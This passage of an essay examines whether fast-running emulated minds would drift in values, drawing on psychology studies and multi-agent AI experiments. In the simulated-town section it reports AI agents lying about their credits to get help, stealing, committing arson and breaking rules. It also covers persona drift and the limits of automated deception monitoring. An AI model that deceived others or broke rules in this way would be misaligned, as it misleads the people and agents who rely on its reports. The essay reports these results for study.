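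Neither study lasted long enough to show whether a change persists for decades. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tests for persistence over shorter periods. Suppose someone supports the death penalty in the first survey and opposes it in the second. If she has really changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she has a settled disposition and merely answered differently that day, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions that American adults answered three times between 2006 and 2014, and settled dispositions fitted the results somewhat better than lasting changes did. Lasting changes were more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

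Their later analysis, described earlier, supported the same conclusion more strongly. *Change in personal culture over the life course* instead uses six long-running surveys to test a model in which early experience has lasting effects but adults can still change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that both sides have asked whether people change instead of how much, which is the question that matters for fast minds.

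In one older study, a small community changed many of its members' political views for life. In the late 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb surveyed students at Bennington College, a new women's college in rural Vermont. Most came from wealthy conservative families, but the staff were liberal, and so were the older students the newcomers admired. In the 1936 presidential election most first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, while only a small minority of the older students did. Researchers traced the women in the 1960s and again in 1984, and found that most were still liberal almost fifty years after leaving. Many had married liberal men and chosen liberal friends, which helped to sustain their views. The change lasted far longer than the drop in benevolence scores among astronauts, which recovered before the astronauts landed.

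### Whether people can foresee their own changes

*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, gives a reason to doubt a volunteer who sincerely promises that a century of isolation would not change what she cares about. It reports studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. In another experiment, participants would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert now by their favourite band of ten years ago.

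Critics object mainly that the studies did not follow the same people over time and that memory may exaggerate past change. Quoidbach and his colleagues partly answered these objections by comparing remembered changes in personality with changes measured in a survey that had followed people for about ten years. The two roughly agreed, but the researchers had no such check for values.

The other objection is that people may predict no change because they don't know which way they will change. If a woman knows that her opinion will probably move by seven points but has no idea in which direction, her best single prediction is her present opinion. She would then predict no change without being under any illusion. This does not explain the concert prices, because someone who expected her tastes to change in any direction should offer less for a future ticket. But part of the gap between prediction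 and memory may not be a mistake.

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between ages 15 and 90, then compared the answers with eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people. The participants thought the Big Five personality traits changed less than almost anything else on the list. In the surveys, the average levels of these traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. Extraversion, which participants thought was the most stable of all, fell by 0.78 standard deviations over the 75 years.

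This shows that people misjudge which characteristics change most. They do expect some change, and gave the Big Five an average of 5.4 on a scale that ran up to 11. The closest the surveys came to measuring a value was the importance of religion. Its yearly rises and falls added up to the smallest total of the 32 characteristics for which Wright and colleagues calculated one. That total describes the average person, though, so one person's gain in faith can cancel out another's loss.

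### Two ways to extend the curve

A fast mind could live through far more years than any of these studies cover, so the forecast depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. The simplest assumption is that the correlation with the starting point falls by a fixed percentage each year. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, about 61 per cent of it is left after 50 years (0.99⁵⁰), 37 per cent after a century and almost nothing after a thousand years.

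The alternative is that part of a person never changes. If that part accounts for a share f of the differences between people, and the rest fades by a constant factor d each year, then

correlation after n years = f + (1 − f)dⁿ

and the correlation levels off at f. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, show that both kinds of curve fit the same data on adult personality, one falling to zero and the other levelling off at about 0.55.

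The table compares steady decay at 99 per cent a year with a levelling curve with f = 0.5 and d = 0.978. The last two columns give the typical distance from the starting point in standard deviations, calculated as √(2(1 − correlation)), which excludes any change in the average.

| Subjective years | Calendar time at s = 1,000 | Correlation, steady decay | Correlation, levelling off | Distance, steady decay | Distance, levelling off |
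|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 days | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1 week | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 18 days | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 0.37 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The curves are nearly identical for twenty years, which is longer than most studies last. At fifty years they differ by 0.05, and a small mistake in the correction for measurement error could hide that difference. For example, an observed correlation of 0.53 becomes 0.66 if the questionnaire's reliability is 0.80, and 0.61 if it is 0.87.

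The fifty-year American study doesn't settle whether the correlation levels off or keeps falling towards zero either. Its uncorrected correlation of 0.23 is close to the floor of about 0.20 that Fraley and Roberts's model predicts for people first tested in adolescence, and Damian and colleagues treat this as evidence for the model. But a steady loss of 2.3 per cent a year would also produce their corrected figure of 0.31. In the Scottish study, the margin of error around the highest correlation ran from −0.03 to 0.27, which includes both zero and 0.20.

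Fraley and Roberts explain that a correlation over one long interval cannot decide between the curves, because they differ in whether the correlation keeps falling as the interval grows. They examined 3,218 correlations from 124 samples and found that the correlation between neuroticism in early childhood and at later ages levelled off at about 0.2 to 0.3. Their model fitted noticeably worse without a permanent component. However, these data mostly end at age 30.

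Studies of adults suggest that any floor on the correlation between people's earlier and later traits is either fairly low or reached slowly. In *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, Anusic and Schimmack (2016) built a model that allows for both permanent and changeable parts. Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) reports their estimate of the permanent part as about 70 per cent, excluding measurement error. But in their model, the correlation for older adults reaches its floor so quickly that people should be no less similar to their earlier selves after twenty years than after ten. In the American survey with three rounds, they were less similar after twenty years on all of the Big Five traits.

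The source of the permanent part also matters. Fraley and Roberts mention genes but note that a constant environment would produce the same curve. A fast mind would lose whatever stability it got from having the same family, town and colleagues. It might also lose some of the stability that comes from genes if its builders left out the slow chemical processes through which genes act on the brain. On the other hand, the model includes people's tendency to choose surroundings that suit them, which slows change, and emulations in virtual surroundings could choose theirs more freely than anyone alive.

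Both curves are less alarming than the earlier model's random walk, in which an isolated mind drifts 32 points from its starting values in a thousand subjective years and keeps drifting. On these curves, even a mind whose values no longer correlate with its original ones is typically only 1.4 standard deviations from where it started, the usual distance between two people picked at random. A researcher who returned after a millennium would be like a stranger, but their values would still be within the human range.

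That limit exists because the curves assume the differences between people stay the same size over time. In ordinary life they roughly do, so something must draw people with extreme scores back towards the middle. A faithful emulation would keep this pull if it comes from human biology, but an isolated mind would lose it if it comes from other people's reactions, and the random walk might then be the better guide. The sponsor also presumably chose the researcher for her values, and so has little reason to be content with a mind whose values are no closer to hers than a stranger's.

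### Boredom or a changed character

Questionnaires can't show what several centuries of life would do to a person. The philosopher Bernard Williams approached the question by argument in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for three hundred years. Bored, cold and indifferent to everything, she refuses another dose and dies.

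Williams starts from categorical desires, his term for desires that give someone a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires depend on her staying alive, such as wanting a comfortable old age if she is going to have one. An endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it was really her and the life was suitably connected to her present aims. Williams argues that it can't meet both conditions for ever. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have had every experience that could matter to someone of that character, and her categorical desires will run out. If her character changes enough to give her new ones, the later life will no longer serve the aims for which she wanted to survive.

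If the argument holds for fast minds, an accelerated researcher will eventually lose interest in her task or start caring about something else. Either would be a problem for her principal. Boredom would be easier to notice, because a bored researcher does less work, while one with new aims might work harder.

John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that many pleasures don't wear out. Someone who has climbed a mountain to prove she can may never want to climb it again, but people can keep enjoying music, food, friendship and prayer throughout their lives if they leave enough time in between. Donald Bruckner added in 2012 that people forget, their desires revive after a rest, and they keep inventing new things to do. In 2009, Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa drew on psychologists' distinction between boredom with a situation and a lasting tendency to be bored,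 and argued that repetition does not seem to cause the lasting kind.

These replies make boredom look avoidable, at least for a few centuries. Williams chose a character who had lived alone with a secret and watched everyone she knew grow old, which might explain her coldness better than her age does. Forgetting is a more worrying remedy, since a researcher who avoids boredom by forgetting may also forget why her principals sent her.

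Fischer also denies that a changed character would be so bad. People accept that they will care about different things at seventy than at twenty, as long as the change comes through experience and reflection rather than something like brainwashing. This is a good answer for the person living the life, but much less useful to a principal who wanted the original aims carried out. Whether the later self may overrule the earlier one is a separate moral question.

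In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler reaches a conclusion similar to Williams's from a different argument. He argues that people value things as they do because their time is limited and they have to choose. Courage, for instance, would mean little to someone who could not die. A mind working on a research project with a fixed end would still feel some pressure to choose, but with a stored backup and no natural lifespan, it would feel less than the people it represented.

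An operator might try editing the emulation so that it never got bored. But what people grow tired of reflects some of their values, so a mind that could contentedly repeat one task for a thousand years would already differ greatly from its original. In Hanson's account, it might still become too inflexible to do the task well.

### Long solitude

Wyeth's worry about insanity is most plausible for a single emulation, which at s = 1,000 would spend 83 years alone in one calendar month. A team of a hundred fast minds would at least have one another for company.

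Most of the evidence on isolation comes from prisons. Henrik Andersen and colleagues followed Danish prisoners awaiting trial and reported in 2000 that 28 per cent of those in solitary confinement developed a psychiatric disorder, compared with 15 per cent of the others. In Colorado, Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues tested about 250 men over a year and found that, on average, prisoners in isolation did not get worse. Critics objected that the study relied heavily on prisoners' self-reports and that some of the comparison group also spent time in isolation. The Danish study seems the safer guide to whether isolation does harm, but most of its isolated prisoners did not develop a disorder.

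Albert Woodfox endured far longer isolation, spending most of 43 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana before his release in 2016. A mind running at s = 1,000 would live through 43 years in about 16 calendar days. Woodfox suffered attacks of panic and claustrophobia, but he remained lucid and kept the political convictions he had formed around the time his isolation began. However, he still had some contact with other people. He talked to men in nearby cells, taught one of them to read, wrote letters and fought his case in court. His memoir may also be unrepresentative, because prisoners who broke down under the same conditions were much less likely to write one.

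Prison adds fear, monotony and a lack of control to solitude. Monotony alone can be hard to bear. In experiments at McGill University in the 1950s, students were paid well to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles and padded cuffs. Most gave up within a few days, and many saw things that were not there. An emulation's operator could easily provide varied surroundings, books and useful work, and the experience of hermits suggests that these help. Christopher Knight lived alone in the Maine woods for 27 years and hardly spoke to anyone, but he was coherent when police caught him stealing food in 2013. He had chosen to be alone and had stolen books and a radio to keep himself occupied.

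These studies and cases are better evidence about symptoms than about values. Severe distress could change what a person cares about, if only by making escape matter more than the task. The easiest way to prevent that distress would be to run a second copy of the same person for company. But the copy would start with the same opinions, so it would be unlikely to notice if those opinions began to drift.

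## What groups of interacting AI agents show

Developers routinely let copies of an AI agent interact with each other, which nobody can yet do with emulations. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so that it can send messages, use tools and keep notes. Two agents can exchange several long messages in the time a person takes to read one, and they can continue for hundreds of turns without human involvement. It is unclear whether they have minds or values, so words such as "norm" and "persona" here describe only what they write and do.

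### Conventions that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports the clearest experiment, in which groups of 24 agents played a trivial naming game. In each exchange, the program picked two agents at random, and each of them chose one of ten letters. Matching choices earned both agents 100 points, and different choices cost them 50. Agents could see their own last five exchanges, but their instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four language models tested, the whole group still settled on one letter by round 15, while the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement in about as many rounds.

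Although all the letters were equally useful, some won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how one model responded to different short histories. With no history, it chose M 51 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. It nearly always repeated its choice after a match and switched after a mismatch.

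The difference appeared after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third exchange, M accounted for 56 per cent of choices. Its lead then grew, because agents kept meeting partners who used it.

Anyone who tested the agents individually, before they had any history, would have found no preference and could not have predicted the group's choice. A sponsor who interviewed every member of a research team before speeding them up might likewise be unable to predict the team's choices.

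Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using it. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the share required ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. With one model, the group abandoned the less favoured letter even without these added agents. These results make it more believable that one stubborn member could redirect a team, as John Adams did on Pitcairn, but the range is too wide to support an estimate for people.

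### Copies of one model left alone together

Anthropic connected two copies of one of its Claude models and gave them no task. Its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 analyses 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, which began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in the average conversation. Most conversations then moved on to lavish gratitude and talk of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points.

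In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton compared the pattern to a feedback loop. This explanation is plausible because each copy's reply is the other's next prompt. If the model tends to answer warmth with slightly more warmth, the conversation will keep getting warmer unless something interrupts it.

Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific job or role, about 13 per cent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. Allowing the copies to end the conversation was more effective at preventing this, because they usually stopped after about seven turns, before it became mystical.

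Newer models end these conversations differently. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the same test on several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations for each model. The blissful ending occurred in 32 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, but in none between models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 mostly finished by exchanging single emoji, while 55 per cent of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in circular discussion of their own failure to end. Some pairs began by inventing a small project, but it faded within a few turns.

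How these conversations end therefore depends on the model's training, and isolation does not lead every model to the same ideas. More generally, the conversations lose direction without an outside goal. A team of fast researchers would have such a goal, at least at first.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups for longer, running five versions of a simulated town for 15 days with ten agents in each. The agents could talk, write diaries, trade credits, propose laws and vote. They could also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade this. An agent "died" if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. The towns had the same rules and roles, and differed only in the language models behind the agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

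| Model | Survivors in its own town | Confirmed deceptions in its own town | Share of actions that broke the rules, own town | Share of actions that broke the rules, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 18 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The towns diverged within the first week. The Grok town lost all its agents within four days, and the GPT-5-mini agents never cast a vote. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the developer's own account, reports that the Gemini town accumulated 683 crimes and that the total was still rising at the end. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour, and committed no crimes.

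But the Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down without help, though the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Counting only broken rules would have missed this. In the mixed town, automated monitoring by a language model flagged 28 possible deceptions, but the researchers could confirm only 12. Some of the flagged statements were truthful reports of another agent's theft or arson.

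Akkil and colleagues use the mixed town to argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it, which they call normative drift. The best evidence is that the Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in their own. But their own town was collapsing, and the agents may have responded to that rather than to their neighbours' example. The evidence that good agents picked up bad habits is much weaker. The two Claude agents in the mixed town broke the rules three times in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

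An agent's model mattered more than the other agents around it, since two of the Gemini agents committed 91 per cent of the mixed town's violations. The figures come from one run per town, although the researchers report that repeated runs had similar outcomes overall. They also used cheap versions of each company's models, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

New practices did emerge in the mixed town, where the two Claude agents started a small research programme amid theft and arson. On day 12, one of them published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, made four predictions to be scored later, and cited four earlier papers from inside the town, including at least one by the other Claude agent.

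### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, is much larger and less controlled. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied it when it had more than two million registered agents. They used software to compare the meaning of the earlier and later halves of each active agent's posts. Most agents had changed little. Those that had changed went in different directions and were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it.

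Upvotes had no measurable effect on what agents wrote next. If agents learned from upvotes, their next posts should have resembled their popular posts more than their unpopular ones, but the results looked the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the scores. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later writing more like that post. No agent or small group of agents stayed influential for long.

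In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a month of activity by 148,000 Moltbook agents and came to almost the opposite conclusion. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. The two studies may have measured different things, since an agent could learn a forum's usual style of posting while continuing to write about the same subjects.

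Researchers also disagree about how hostile the agents on Moltbook are. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarises one study of 39,026 posts, which found that toxic replies were rare, and another of 19,802 posts, which found widespread hostility to humans and coordinated networks of bots. If one person runs hundreds of agents, an apparent norm among them may only be that person's instructions, so Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents develop by themselves.

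*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a society of agents can't keep its original safety rules if it is completely isolated and keeps retraining itself on its own output. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. If each generation learns only from the one before, no generation can recover information about the original rules that an earlier one lost.

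The theorem says that information about the rules can't increase, but it doesn't say that any must be lost. A society could preserve all of it by keeping an exact copy of the rules and consulting it in every generation. The argument is stronger for groups that pass on their rules only by example. It also covers only information about the rules, so a group could remember its founders' rules perfectly and no longer care about them.

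### Whether personas last

Developers usually give an agent a persona through written instructions at the start of a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which an older model drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one likely cause, which is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model is processing, so they influence each new reply less. The model then tends to return to its default behaviour, whereas the worry about fast minds is that they will move away from the values they started with.

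The subject of the conversation also matters. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several kinds of topic, with another AI model playing the user. They used the target model's internal activity to measure how far it moved from its usual assistant persona. It stayed close while coding or helping with writing, but moved much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI itself. If people were similar, researchers who spent their days on mathematics might change less than those who debated their own nature. However, the study measured changes in persona, which may not reflect changes in values.

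Starting with the wrong values can be a bigger problem than drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,200 personas from real people's answers to the World Values Survey and paired them for about 4,000 conversations on topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. Agents stored a summary of each conversation and saw it in later ones. Only 2 to 7 per cent of personas drifted substantially, but more than half failed to express their assigned values from the start.

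An observer who saw these agents only at the end could easily have mistaken the initial failure for drift. A badly copied emulation could cause the same confusion. The population also ended up with a different mix of values from the survey respondents. Personas with moderate values tended to become more traditional and more concerned with security, and some rare combinations of values became too common.

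*ContextEcho* (2026) covers much longer histories, including a coding session of 9,643 steps. It tested whether 23 models from ten organisations still behaved like the assistants their developers had released after they were shown the record of such work. Some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Replacing the long record with a summary did not reliably restore the original persona, but adding an "anchor" moved all 23 models back towards it. However, each model was reading another system's work, so it is still unknown how far the models would drift over long sessions of their own.

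There seems to be no published experiment on whether periodic messages from people reduce such changes. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running identical groups of agents for several weeks, sending some groups a human message every hour, day or week, sending others an automatic reminder of the same length, and leaving the rest alone. Comparing the messages with the reminders would show whether human contact adds anything beyond repeating the instructions.

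### What carries over to people

The greatest difference from people is that an agent's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed while it runs. Anything that changes is in its context, the text it is currently processing, or in notes that it and other agents can read. Without that text, the agent is the same as when it started. In this respect, the agents resemble the uploads davidad expected, which could not form memories, rather than fast minds that keep learning. The stability of agents on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that people would be stable.

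Language models also learn by imitating human text, which contains many stories about founding towns, writing constitutions and machines becoming conscious. When agents do these things, they may be imitating those stories rather than responding to their situation. There is no good way to convert their activity into subjective time. A month on Moltbook might correspond to a year of human experience, a century or nothing, so none of these studies can give a value for σ in the earlier model.

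Conventions are also a poor proxy for values. An agent loses nothing by switching from Q to M and has no reason to think M is right. But people resist giving up a belief about cruelty or loyalty, even when everyone around them has. Ashery and colleagues leave conventions about sensitive matters such as gender and race to future work.

A group can reach a shared norm that none of its members had at the start, without a leader or a plan. This finding does carry over to emulated people, because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to language models. A simple mathematical model of the naming game produces the same result, and so did an experiment with human players in 2015. A norm can also form quickly. Fifteen rounds among 24 agents is a few hundred exchanges, which would take about an hour of calendar time if they ran one after another at ten seconds each. If 24 emulated people took a minute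 over each exchange, with all twelve pairs talking at once, they would need about half an hour of subjective time, or about two calendar seconds at s = 1,000.

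## Keeping fast minds in regular contact with ordinary society

If an isolated group of fast minds can settle on a new norm in two calendar seconds, a sponsor might try to keep the group in regular contact with ordinary society. This contact, called re-synchronization, is meant to keep the minds' values close to those of their principals. Ordinary people could argue with the fast minds, react to their ideas and answer questions that no library covers. But a fast mind would have to slow down to talk with them.

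### Who has proposed it

Nobody seems to have published a timetable for keeping fast minds in contact with ordinary society, but several people have suggested parts of one. Sandberg comes closest, although his concern is the emulation's own welfare. He writes that a very fast emulation would be isolated from biological humans "by their glacial slowness". Human rights mostly involve dealings with other people and institutions, so he argues that to enjoy those rights, emulations "need to have access to real-time interaction".

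Hanson quotes this passage in *Random Rights Are Bad*, on Overcoming Bias, and objects that such a right would take options away. Requiring human speed would make an emulation that runs a thousand times slower than a person up to a thousand times more expensive, so fewer would exist. A reader replied that emulations could waive the right. That is a good answer if the aim is to protect emulations, but it makes the right a poor safeguard against value divergence, because the minds whose values had diverged most might be the first to waive it. To prevent that, a sponsor would have to make contact a condition of the work.

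Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes only one remedy for drift, which is continual study of the original. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post about raising people's intelligence with brain-computer interfaces, recommends enhancing them in cohorts, partly so that "social starvation" doesn't lead anyone astray. A cohort might keep its members sane, but the whole group could still drift.

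### The price in speed

Suppose a fast mind spends a share f of its subjective life at human speed and the rest at speed-up s. In one subjective year, the slow part takes f calendar years and the fast part takes (1 − f)/s, so

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

At s = 1,000, a mind that spends 10 per cent of its life at human speed has an overall speed-up of about 10. Spending 1 per cent gives a speed-up of about 91, and 0.1 per cent gives about 500. If f is the fraction of life spent at human speed, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/f, however fast the hardware. A mind that can run a million times faster than a brain but spends a tenth of its life with ordinary people experiences only about ten years in a calendar year.

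Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the steps that must run in sequence soon take most of the time. Gwern Branwen applies the law to accelerated thinking in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. The chamber, from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, gives its occupants a year for every day outside, but no messages can pass in or out. Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for it, because most projects include steps that must happen in the real world. Google could send programmers in and have a year's worth of new code the next day, but it would still have to test and release that code at ordinary speed.

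Isolation would also make the thinking worse. A researcher with nobody to object can waste a year on an unproductive line of research, and a group can do so together. Branwen expects that academics who isolated themselves for a millennium would almost certainly be "a sheer waste of human capital". If so, some contact would improve the research enough to be worthwhile.

Unlike the chamber's occupants, emulations could send messages, switch to another task while they waited, or slow down. If a team at s = 1,000 had to wait a calendar day for an experiment, its members could spend that day with ordinary people instead of waiting 2.7 subjective years. They would give up nothing by doing this unless they had other useful work to do.

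The table shows what some familiar amounts of contact would cost.

| Contact at human speed, in subjective time | Share of life | Overall speed-up, s = 5 | Overall speed-up, s = 100 | Overall speed-up, s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour a day | 4.2% | 4.3 | 20 | 23 |
| Two weeks a year | 3.8% | 4.3 | 21 | 25 |
| One hour a week | 0.6% | 4.9 | 63 | 144 |
| One hour a month | 0.14% | 5.0 | 88 | 422 |
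| One hour a year | 0.01% | 5.0 | 99 | 898 |

A weekly hour-long phone call home is modest contact by human standards, but a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would have to slow to ordinary speed for each call, which would cut its average speed-up to 144. A week of the fast mind's time takes about ten minutes, so the friend it calls would have only that long between calls. She would be on the phone for 86 per cent of calendar time, if she never slept, while the fast mind would spend less than 1 per cent of its life talking to her. She could easily believe they were still close when the fast mind had come to think of her as a distant acquaintance.

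*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that early emulations will run at no more than five times human speed. At that speed, making the same call every subjective week would take up only about 3 per cent of the cost of running an emulation, which the memo estimates at about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. An hour of slow conversation would cost about as much as an hour of fast work because, as Grace noted, a slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one.

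### Long gaps and short visits

To preserve most of the speed-up, a sponsor might let the fast minds out for only one day in every thirty. At s = 1,000, this keeps the overall speed-up at 967, but the other 29 days last 79 subjective years. A researcher who talked to ordinary people at the age of 30 would next do so at 109. In the earlier model, a mind's values typically drift nine points at random over such a gap, so they would differ considerably from its principals' values for much of the time, even if every visit fully realigned them.

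Shorter gaps are better. A subjective year lasts about nine calendar hours, so a mind that spent an hour with ordinary people every subjective year would meet them two or three times a day. Its average speed-up would still be about 900. Over a calendar year, it would have about 900 hours of conversation, or 22 working weeks, spread over nine subjective centuries.

Whether one hour of conversation a year is enough depends on how much of the gap it closes. At the rates used in the earlier table, the ordinary contact of living among other people closed about a tenth of any gap in a year and kept the typical random gap to 2.2 points. To match that, a single annual hour would have to close about 11 per cent of the gap.

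### Letters, newcomers and visits home

A fast mind can communicate by letter without slowing down, because it can keep working until the answer arrives. One reader on Overcoming Bias expected emulations of different speeds to rely on such messages, much as people already text instead of calling. Another compared a conversation across speeds to a game that is tennis for the slow player and chess by mail for the fast one.

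Answering letters from fast minds would take a large staff. Suppose each of a hundred fast minds at s = 1,000 sends one letter every subjective week, and an ordinary person needs an hour to write a thoughtful answer. A subjective week lasts ten calendar minutes, so about 600 people would have to be writing at any moment, or some 2,500 if they worked normal shifts. A project of this size could afford that. Each answer would arrive after six subjective weeks, slightly faster than the post between Washington and Mexico City in 1847. Readers have less chance to notice a misunderstanding in a letter than in a conversation, but a sponsor could combine frequent letters with rare meetings.

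Newly emulated people would not slow the team down either, since they could talk to the others at full speed from their first day. Even a few would help to preserve variety, as in Deffner and colleagues' simulations. One newcomer every subjective decade would mean a hundred in a calendar year at s = 1,000. According to the 2026 memo, a human scan would probably take two to four months even with the help of very advanced AI. The team would live through 170 to 330 years in that time. But the sponsor could scan the newcomers before the project began and start them one at a time, so even the last would arrive with values at most a year or so out of date.

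Supplying the scans would be harder. Equipment that scanned one brain every three months would take 25 years to provide a hundred newcomers, though a sponsor who had already scanned a hundred founders could presumably scan more. The newcomers would also come from the same unusual pool of volunteers as the founders.

Newcomers from ordinary society might not keep its views for long. A newcomer would be outnumbered a hundred to one by colleagues who were centuries ahead in their field, and would have strong reasons to adopt their opinions. Newcomers who arrived in groups and had a guaranteed say in decisions would probably keep their own views longer.

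Rotation home, which kept some colonial officials from adopting local loyalties, works badly at high speed. While a researcher spent one calendar month at home, her colleagues at s = 1,000 would live through 83 years, and she would return unable to follow their work. At s = 5 she would miss only five months. A sponsor of very fast minds might do better to make the move home permanent. The blog Cold Takes mentions copies that run fast for a while and then retire at slow speed. Retired researchers could explain the project to outsiders, although at s = 1,000 their knowledge would be 38 years out of date after two calendar weeks.

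Another reader on Overcoming Bias suggested that a fast mind could hold conversations in a separate process that ran as slowly as necessary. If that process were a full copy of the person, the copy, not the original, would make friends and change its mind. Unless somebody could merge the two, the fast original would learn about the conversation only from the copy's report. The copy might still be unusually good at explaining what it had learned, since it would know exactly what the original believed when the copy was made.

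### Capping the speed

A sponsor could instead run everyone more slowly. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because processors would still be slower and its effects would be more gradual. A speed cap would be a deliberate way to seek the same benefit.

Capping s at 10 allows almost the same amount of thinking per calendar year as running at s = 1,000 and spending a tenth of subjective life at human speed. Only the second arrangement gives each mind live contact with ordinary people, for about 36 days per subjective year. But the cap makes supervision easier. A human adviser who sleeps for eight hours misses about three subjective days under the cap, but could miss all 329 days of the year's fast part under the other arrangement. The cap also makes correspondence bearable, since a reply that takes a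 human a day to write arrives after ten subjective days.

The main objection to a cap is that a rival who ran the same minds at s = 1,000 would get a hundred times as much thinking done. This matters less if hardware limits everybody to about five times human speed, or if governments have agreed to halt the race. A cap could also be hard to enforce. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is more likely to be destabilising if computing time is easy to steal, and capped minds might then also find faster hardware elsewhere.

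One comment on Overcoming Bias proposed taxing fast minds and speeding up others, instead of slowing anyone down. That might prevent a few fast minds from gaining too much power, but it would widen the gap with biological people, whom nobody can speed up.

The sponsor could start with a cap of s = 5, measure how far values moved over several subjective years, and raise the cap only if the gap stayed small. A small gap early on would not justify a jump to s = 1,000, because a weak drift in one direction is hard to detect over a few years.

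### Values or manners

Research suggests that brief contact can build goodwill between people. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that contact between groups usually reduces prejudice, especially when the groups meet as equals and work towards a common goal. In a 2016 experiment in Miami, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. An hour of contact a year might therefore do more good than its length suggests.

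But people can like one another without agreeing. Someone who leaves a religious village for a city may visit her parents every year, go to church with them, and return with her opinions unchanged. She has kept the village's manners and still loves her parents, but she might represent the village poorly. The students at Bennington who changed their politics for life were surrounded by liberals for years. A fast mind would be surrounded by other fast minds and would only occasionally visit ordinary people.

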